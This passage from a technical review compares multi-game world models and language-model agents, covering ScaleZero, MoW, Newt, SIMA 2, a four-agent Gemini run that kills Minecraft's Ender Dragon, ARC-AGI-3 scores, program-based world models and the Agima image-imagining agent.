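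Pu and colleagues support this with a bound on the conflict within such a layer. Early in training, when the router picks more or less at random, the bound is proportional to the chance that at least two of K games pick the same one of M experts:

$$1 - \frac{M!}{(M-K)!\,M^K}$$

With eight experts, this is 12.5% for two games and 79% for five. With nine or more games it is 100%, so at this stage the bound gives no guarantee for 26 games. The benefit has to come later, when the router has learned to send different games to different experts. Even then, some of the 26 games must share an expert, since there are only eight.

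### ScaleZero against 26 specialists

| Agent | Mean | Median | Parameters | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniZero, 26 separate networks | 38% | 21% | 44 million each | about 8 GPU-days in total |
| UniZero, one network | 31% | 16% | 160 million | about 40 GPU-days |
| ScaleZero, one network | 39% | 16% | 366 million | about 48 GPU-days |

ScaleZero recovered most of the performance lost by sharing one model across games. Pu and colleagues claim that sharing gives a net benefit, but a one-point lead in the mean, with a lower median, is weak evidence for that. They attribute the lower median to a few unusual or hard-to-explore games, such as Private Eye. One ScaleZero network has about a third as many parameters as 26 specialists combined, but it took six times as much computation to train.

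The specialists are also a fairly weak baseline. The best single-game agents on Atari 100k play at about human level, while all three agents here averaged less than 40% of that. Part of the gap may arise because Pu and colleagues used sticky actions, which many Atari 100k studies do not.

ScaleZero also learned 18 control tasks and four text adventures about as well as specialists, but with a separate network for each group. Pu and colleagues leave a single network for all 48 tasks to future work. On the control tasks, they also tried dropping each task once the agent solved it, freezing the existing weights, and adding small sets of new ones for the remaining tasks. The agent then needed 28.5% less play to match the specialists, but they didn't test this on Atari.

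### What Atari games do not have in common

Games interfere with each other in a shared model partly because the same joystick action has different effects in different games. UniZero gives every game the full set of 18 joystick actions so that the network learns a single action set. In Pong, "up" does nothing and "right" moves the paddle up, while in Freeway "up" moves the chicken across the road.

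Rewards also differ in size. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a good game of Crazy Climber earns tens of thousands. If a network predicted a value of 10,000 in one game and 1 in another, each with a 10% error, the squared errors would be 1,000,000 and 0.01, and the second game would have almost no effect on training. UniZero and ScaleZero therefore sort rewards and values into a fixed set of bins and train the network to pick the right bin, so the loss no longer grows with the square of the score.

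Handling images from many games is also difficult. In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of STORM on all 26 games, and the model confused some games with others in its imagined frames. Their own agent, MoW, starts with a warm-up that groups games with similar gradients. Each group then has its own image encoder, reward predictor and value function. MoW chooses experts by game, whereas ScaleZero chooses them by piece of input. This lets each MoW expert receive whole sequences of a game and learn how it unfolds.

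MoW also rescales each game's loss L so that its contribution to the total is roughly

$$\frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4/L}}$$

A game with a loss of 100 then counts for 0.99 and a game with a loss of 1 for 0.62, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to about 1.6.

One MoW network reached a mean score of 110.4% on Atari 100k with half as many parameters as 26 separate STORM networks, which reached 114.2%. MoW came much closer to the leading agents than ScaleZero did. But a few games can dominate a mean, and MoW achieved its score by sharing less of its network across games.

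The rules of different games can also contradict each other. The player should touch the moving object in Pong but avoid it in Freeway. A single rule about moving objects would be wrong in one of the games, so the network has to learn which game it is in and store the two rules separately. ScaleZero's latent states form a distinct cluster for each game, which suggests that it does this.

### Two hundred tasks

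*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) extended TD-MPC2 to 200 tasks. Most involve simulated robots, but 27 are Atari games and 19 are small arcade games. The paper's agent, Newt, has one network with no separate heads. Giving it a written instruction for each task raised its average score from 0.371 to 0.438.

Newt did better overall than the model-free agents that Hansen and colleagues tested, but in Atari it was often no better than a policy that only copied demonstrations. They suspect this is because "many Atari games have little in common beyond their action space". Newt also depended on 200 specialist TD-MPC2 agents for its demonstrations. Together, these agents had played a billion steps, ten times as many as Newt.

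Searching the model may not explain why this approach works. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained MR.Q on the same 200 tasks. MR.Q, which learns to predict but never plans, learned faster than Newt at first and finished with a similar score. In four groups of tasks, even an agent that trained no predictive model matched or beat Newt. Most of these tests used a tenth of Newt's original training, so they are better evidence about early learning than about final performance.

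Other 2026 work has focused on robots. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) presents a 16-million-parameter world model for up to 14 tasks with one simulated humanoid. Sharing one model across tasks should be easier there because the body and the physics stay the same. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) starts from a TD-MPC2 model trained on 70 tasks and tries to add 10 more without losing the old skills.

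### Tasks the model has never seen

UniZero and ScaleZero cannot attempt a new game without further training, because they would have no heads for it. Newt can, because it needs only an instruction for the new task. On 20 new tasks, Newt scored 0.192 before any practice, against 0.013 for an untrained network. After 100,000 steps of practice on each task, it reached 0.868, while an agent that started from scratch reached 0.480. In a separate test on 28 new tasks, MR.Q did slightly better than Newt, scoring 0.13 against 0.09 before practice and 0.62 against 0.55 after 200,000 steps. So earlier training helped both agents, but most of their skill came from practice on the new task.

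Newt's transfer to new tasks can be fragile. When Hansen and colleagues asked it to push an unfamiliar object by name, it succeeded 0.3% of the time, but it succeeded 21% of the time when they called the same object a cube, a word from its training. In picking tasks, the same change of wording lowered success from 10.5% to zero.

In the most direct test of a world model that works from the screen, Hansen and Wang gave their model the ten tasks held out from its training, which include small arcade games. Its tokenizer reproduced the new screens with more than 100 times the squared error it had on familiar tasks. Its predicted videos were much less accurate than repeating the last frame.

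They then trained the model further on 50 recordings per task from different kinds of players. Random play scored 0.118 on planning. Picture accuracy is measured in decibels, and each extra 10 decibels means a squared error one-tenth as large.

| Extra training data | Picture accuracy | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17.2 | 0.276 |
| recordings in which nobody acts | 34.7 | 0.163 |
| random actions | 35.8 | 0.228 |
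| play chosen to expose the model's mistakes | 36.1 | 0.325 |
| human play | 37.1 | 0.362 |
| all of these and expert play | 37.9 | 0.390 |

The model planned better than random play even without extra data, so some knowledge of how actions move things probably carried over. Training on recordings without actions doubled the image accuracy, measured in decibels, but lowered the planning score. The model had learned what the new tasks look like, but not how the player's actions affect them. The scores come from only three attempts per task, so small differences between rows mean little.

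Perception is the easiest part to transfer. Wan 2.1's image compressor, trained on far more varied video, reproduced the new tasks as accurately as the old ones, at about 36.5 decibels. But good general vision doesn't guarantee better play. Pu and colleagues tried a pretrained image encoder in ScaleZero and found no consistent gain.

### Games the model has never seen

A new level of a familiar game is an easier test because the rules and controls stay the same, but results are mixed. The agents in *Imagined Autocurricula* did well on unseen levels after training only in a learned model. In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, searching with a learned model helped only slightly in new Pac-Man mazes.

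Tests on new games usually allow further training. *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a model trained on recordings of 15 Atari games and tested on how efficiently it transfers to five others. According to *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), pretrained world models still need thousands of steps or more from each new game. One exception is AdaWorld, which adapts after a few interactions. It learned from *latent actions*, codes that stand for what the player did.

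*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* introduces MechEval, which measures how many times a neural world model must see a game rule in action before it predicts the rule's effect. A person may need to see a key open a door only once, but a score after thousands of steps does not show how quickly a model learned such a rule. MechEval is based on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The test takes the rules from each game's program and checks the model's prediction each time a rule comes into play.

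No published study appears to have trained one world model on many large games and then had an agent use it to play another large game without further training. None of the multi-game agents described here trained on StarCraft II, Dota 2 or Minecraft.

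## Language-model agents that play without a learned simulator

Some researchers have pursued general play by connecting a language model to a game without training a simulator of that game. The model has already learned from a great deal of text about games and programming. The biggest result so far comes from Minecraft.

### How four agents killed the Ender Dragon

Killing the Ender Dragon takes much longer than finding a diamond. Players must build a portal to a dangerous region called the Nether and collect materials there for twelve Eyes of Ender. They use the Eyes to find and open a second portal, to the End, where ten crystals keep healing the dragon. Faldor and colleagues count thirteen steps in the task that depend on one another.

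Four copies of a coding agent, running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, play in a newly generated Minecraft world. Each copy controls a player through Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. The agent writes a short program, for example to walk somewhere and mine all the iron within 16 blocks, and Mineflayer carries it out. The agent then reads a text report of the player's position, health, inventory and any errors, and writes the next program. Its instructions include the objective but no strategy or roles.

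The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, or 670 steps of the game, so one decision covered about 40 times as much play as one of Dreamer's 16-step rollouts. Mineflayer's route planner and the program's checks handled those steps, so the agents did not need to predict them one by one.

Within two hours the team had iron tools, diamonds and a lit Nether portal. Bringing back blaze powder, which comes from monsters in the Nether, took more than six hours. To find the second portal, one agent threw an Eye of Ender from two places, recorded the direction in which each flew, and calculated where the two lines crossed. The calculated point was 43 metres from the right room.

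The fight in the End took nearly 14 hours. About 21 hours into the run, an agent pointed out that the crystals were restoring the dragon's health and that players could reach them by stacking dirt. The team needed another 4 hours and 40 minutes to destroy all ten crystals, and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

The run lasted 27 hours and 14 minutes and involved 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Its four players spent a combined 109 player-hours, compared with a median of 45 hours for people who finish the game. The language model cost about $520 at its introductory list price, or $1,040 at the standard price.

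### Recovering from 605 deaths

Dreamer 4's failures compounded along its chain of subtasks, but an agent that can retry a failed step avoids this. If each of thirteen steps succeeds half the time, an agent with one attempt at each would finish one game in 8,192 on average, while an agent that can repeat each step until it works would need an average of 26 attempts in total.

Retrying takes this little effort only if a failure doesn't undo earlier progress. A player who dies in Minecraft drops everything they are carrying, but their buildings and teammates remain. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender. It and a teammate told a third agent exactly where the items were and when they would vanish, and the third agent recovered them with two and a half minutes left.

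The agents also have to remember why they failed. They kept shared notes on locations, dangers and faults in their tools, and reused code. All four agents used one helper function, which works around a fault in Mineflayer's crafting, in a total of 655 programs. The notes lasted the whole run, while Dreamer 4 has access to only the last 9.6 seconds.

### What the text interface made easier

Mineflayer reports exactly which blocks surround a player, including those behind solid rock. This makes it much easier to find diamonds, which Dreamer 4 did in only 0.7% of games. The agents could also read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase. They did not have to interpret images, and the route planner steered them around obstacles.

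The game ran on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Gemini 4 Argon had also learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. The records show no sign that the agents used their web search tool for the game, but they could have learned the main steps in training. Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, which shows that a win is possible but not how often the setup would succeed.

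Two earlier hobby projects reported killing the dragon, with more help. One gave 37 ready-made Minecraft tools to a Claude Opus 5 agent playing on Normal difficulty. The other used a fixed world and Peaceful difficulty.

### SIMA 2 plays from the screen

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 works without these aids. It receives 720p video and returns key presses and mouse movements, as a person would. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes how the team first trained a small Gemini model on recordings of people playing seven commercial games and three research environments, along with written instructions, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result.

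The training on play was essential. When the team gave ordinary Gemini models the same kind of control, the small one completed 3.2% of tasks and the larger Pro model 7.0%, even after the team had worked on the prompts. These were 2025 models, but knowing about games from text did not enable them to play from the screen.

The team also tested SIMA 2 on two games it had not been trained on. In Minecraft, it succeeded at least once in 26 of 50 kinds of task, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie. SIMA 1, which was not built on a language model, did so in only two. In ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, SIMA 2 found a campfire and used unfamiliar menus, while SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up a nearby object.

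The team recruited people who play video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they completed about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. The team considers SIMA 2 close to this level but warns against a direct comparison, because people failed mostly by running out of time, while the agent failed because it explored badly. People also improved within two or three tasks.

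SIMA 2 can improve in a new game too, though more slowly. In ASKA, one Gemini model proposed tasks and another rated videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on its own rated play. After several rounds, its ratings passed 50, the threshold for success, on every task in a fixed set. This stage of training needed no human demonstrations, but the ratings served as both the training signal and the measure of progress, so some of the gain could come from learning what earns high ratings rather than playing better.

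These tasks are all short, and some in the training games allow only three seconds. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story game it had never seen, while a person told it what to do next. SIMA 2 has shown that controls and vision carry over to new games, and the Gemini 4 team has shown that a language model can keep to a plan for a day, but neither has done both.

### Games that the model has not read about

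Minecraft is one of the most written-about games, so an agent's success there is weak evidence that it can play unfamiliar ones. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in games where they can rely less on online text, including two fan-made Pokémon games. Leading language models are familiar with official releases such as *Pokémon Red*, but they could recall less than 30% of the steps needed to progress through the fan-made games, so an agent has to discover the rest by playing.

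Another part of the test has 500 short tasks across ten Game Boy games from five series. In each series, the agent may practise in one game for as long as it likes and then faces tasks in another. It sees only the screen, presses only the console's buttons, and gets no demonstrations, documentation or rewards.

The best method Ashok and colleagues tried looks for stretches of play that end in a very unusual screen, on the theory that something important has just happened. A model that reads images then uses these stretches to write a guide to the game. This method had only partial success, but it consistently did better than approaches that learned a world model or tried to discover reusable skills. So for agents that start from a language model, world modelling was not the best use of practice time in these games.

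### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100% in a year

ARC-AGI-3 gives agents less prior knowledge to rely on. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation designed to be new. Each screen is a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours, and the player gets no rules or stated goal. The score measures how few actions an agent needs compared with people playing for the first time, so an agent that solves every level can still lose points for using too many actions.

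ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in May 2026. By November, several models were close to the maximum. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with scores under a standard setup. The standard-setup score for GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for the other three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the competition's December results.

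| Model | Month in 2026 | Highest listed score | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 100% | 70.3% |

The large gaps between the columns come mostly from differences in memory. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with similar changes, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game. Under the official setup, no leading model had solved any level of that game beyond the first.

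With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It learned the rules of a new game without training a network on it, yet it showed the sample efficiency that researchers claim is the main advantage of learned world models.

Smaller models can do well too. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose entries had to run offline, with 72.56%. ARC Prize (2026) describes an earlier entry from the same team that used a small open model and treated each game as a coding problem. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one processor. It tests guesses about the rules with a few actions at a time and keeps files of the guesses it has confirmed and rejected.

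These games, however, are much simpler than the ones in earlier sections. They are deterministic, have fixed goals and wait for the player to move, so a model can think as long as it needs. AlphaStar had to respond in about a tenth of a second, against an opponent whose army it mostly couldn't see.

### World models written as programs

Many of the ARC-AGI-3 agents do use a world model, but one that the agent writes as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a system called Schema that works this way:

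1. The agent takes some actions and records what happens.
2. It decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
3. It writes the rules as a program f that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
4. It runs the program on everything recorded so far. If a prediction is wrong, it revises the program.
5. It searches inside the program for a plan, carries it out in the game, and returns to step 3 if the game does something unexpected.

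In a deterministic game, the program has to satisfy

$$f(s_t, a_t) = s_{t+1} \quad \text{for every recorded step } t$$

and a single mismatch proves it wrong. A neural network never fits its data exactly, so a small error there doesn't show whether it has missed a rule. The program also has no compounding error once its rules are right. In the lost-ball example, a correct program would never lose the ball, so a search could look as far ahead as the computer allows.

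A program can pass the check and still be wrong. Suppose a door opens on move 12, just after the player picks up a key. "The key opens the door" and "the door opens after 12 moves" both fit the record. To find out which is right, the agent has to restart and wait 12 moves without picking up the key. A program that only listed every recorded frame would also pass, but it would predict nothing new. Like a neural model, a program is reliable only where the data rules out the alternatives, but its author can read the rule and design an experiment to test it.

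On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it. Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the score somewhat. Schema also changes how the model stores and reviews its experience, so the program may not account for all of the gain. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another agent, Tycho, which can have a separate program builder construct a tested, executable world model. Tycho scored 100% on the public games at a cost of $2,986.

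GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the strongest models don't always need to run such a program. Astra wrote its rules and plans as short symbolic notes to carry forward, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two moving parts. ARC Prize calls these notes compact symbolic world models. Astra could run code only in a separate test. There, for a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle fights and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with the screen.

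The approach is older than ARC-AGI-3. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* that WorldCoder used a language model to build a program from an agent's experience and then planned with it. Their own study skips this learning step by giving a coding agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, the source code of an environment. The agent reads the rules and writes a program that plays, which it can then improve by watching the program play or by studying recordings.

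In tests that included SMAC's small StarCraft II battles, the programs matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with far less play. The programs don't call a language model while they play, which makes the method suitable for fast games. The Gemini 4 players, in contrast, had a program running only about 40% of the time and spent the rest reading, thinking and writing.

The method needs the game's source code, which buyers of a commercial game don't get. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the code, the same agent no longer had a clear benefit. With the code, their agent is therefore closer to AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess, than to an agent that must work out the rules itself.

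Writing the rules also becomes harder as games become more complex. The program needs a list of objects, which is easy to extract from a grid of 16 colours but much harder to extract from a 3D scene. If events are random, one wrong prediction doesn't refute a rule, and the agent needs many observations to estimate each probability. Nobody has shown an agent inferring a full program for a game like StarCraft II, where the program would also have to predict the opponent's decisions.

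### Imagining the next picture

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) introduces Agima, a single network that proposes an action, generates an image of the outcome before taking it, and then reads that image to propose the next action. Unlike the agents above, Agima has a learned simulator, but the simulator is part of the same network that reasons in words.

Agima first learned from example solutions that mix actions, images and comments on the results. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for solving tasks, with no guidance on how to use its images. It learned to imagine one plan first and to consider another only if the first seemed to fail.

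One test was Sokoban, where a wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Agima trained on puzzles with two boxes and was then tested on puzzles with four, seeing the real board only once every five moves. Before any reinforcement learning, it solved 40%, while a version trained on the same tasks without images solved 2%.

The researchers replaced Agima's images during play to test whether it used them. The table gives success rates with five moves between real observations.

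| What Agima sees while planning | Sokoban | Pac-Man | Maze | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its own predicted images | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| blank images | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| the last real image, repeated | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| the true outcome of each action | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |

The blank images are a somewhat unfair test, since Agima never trained on them and might fail for that reason alone. The accurate images in the last row do not have this problem. They more than doubled success in Pac-Man and Push-T, so Agima's choices depend on what the images show, and errors in its predictions caused many of its losses.

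In Sokoban, giving the agent true images added only three points, so its predictions were already good enough and its remaining failures came from choosing bad moves. Prediction mattered more in Pac-Man, where the ghosts move as well as the player.

Errors compounded again in longer plans. When Agima had to plan an entire maze without seeing it again, it succeeded in 3% of attempts, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which planned in words. These are small puzzles with simple pictures, and an error in a 3D game would be harder to spot.

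### Is a language model's knowledge a world model?

Gemini 4 Argon had knowledge of how Minecraft works before the run began. Whether the agent killed the dragon with a learned world model depends on whether that knowledge counts as one. If it doesn't, the run shows that an agent can finish a very large game without a learned world model.

The argument for counting a language model's knowledge as a world model is that a world model is a function that predicts what happens next, however the system stores it. A language model can predict that a player who mines diamond ore with a stone pickaxe gets nothing, or that lava will burn a player who falls in. It can make such predictions about actions the agent hasn't taken, which planning requires. On this view, the agent uses its world model whenever it reasons about a plan in words.

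The argument against counting a language model as a world model uses a stricter definition, under which a world model must give usable predictions for any state and action, over many steps. Most writing about games is advice on how to play well, which may teach a network what good players do without teaching it what happens when a player does something else. A world model of Pong trained only on good players' games has the same fault. A language model might also know each rule separately but fail to keep track of the whole state after 50 actions.

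A planner that relies on this knowledge is also very slow. The Gemini 4 team called its model about 24,000 times in 27 hours. MuZero queries its learned model that many times in 32 seconds of Atari play. Each call did far more than a single MuZero simulation does, but the agents could not have searched thousands of possible futures before each decision.

The run offers evidence for both views. The agents could work out where the stronghold was and what would happen to dropped items, which takes prediction as well as recall. But they had been fighting the dragon for hours before one of them pointed out that the crystals were healing it. Guides to the game explain this, and Gemini 4 Argon knew the game well. Either the agents did not use that knowledge when they planned their attacks, or they did know about the crystals but saw no way to reach them. The result alone doesn't show which explanation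 is right.

Several experiments could:

- Ask the model to predict the result of actions that no guide recommends, from many different states, and check the answers in the real game. If it has learned only good play, its accuracy should fall sharply on bad moves.
- Change a rule without telling the agent, for example by making a wooden pickaxe cost twelve planks instead of three. After one failed attempt, an agent with a usable model should plan to collect more wood for every later pickaxe, while one that relies on remembered recipes should keep returning to the old number.
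- Replace the agent's written prediction with a false one, as the Agima tests did with images, and see whether its next action changes. If it doesn't, the prediction was a comment on a decision that the agent had reached another way.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to such a test so far, because its games are new and the agent can't have read their rules. GPT-6 Astra still learned the games quickly, which shows that a language model can build a model of a game as it plays. Its score fell from 99.9% to 62.7% when it lost its hidden reasoning between moves, although its weights were the same. Much of what it knew about each game was therefore in its working memory, and the weights supplied the ability to work it out. Some of the lost reasoning may have been unfinished plans rather than rules, and we can't separate the two from the scores.

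The answer may also differ between games. A language model has learned Minecraft's rules in training but may not be able to use them to predict what happens next. In a new puzzle game, it has to write the rules down before it can plan, and anyone can check those notes or programs. No published study appears to have run the three experiments above on a game as large as Minecraft.
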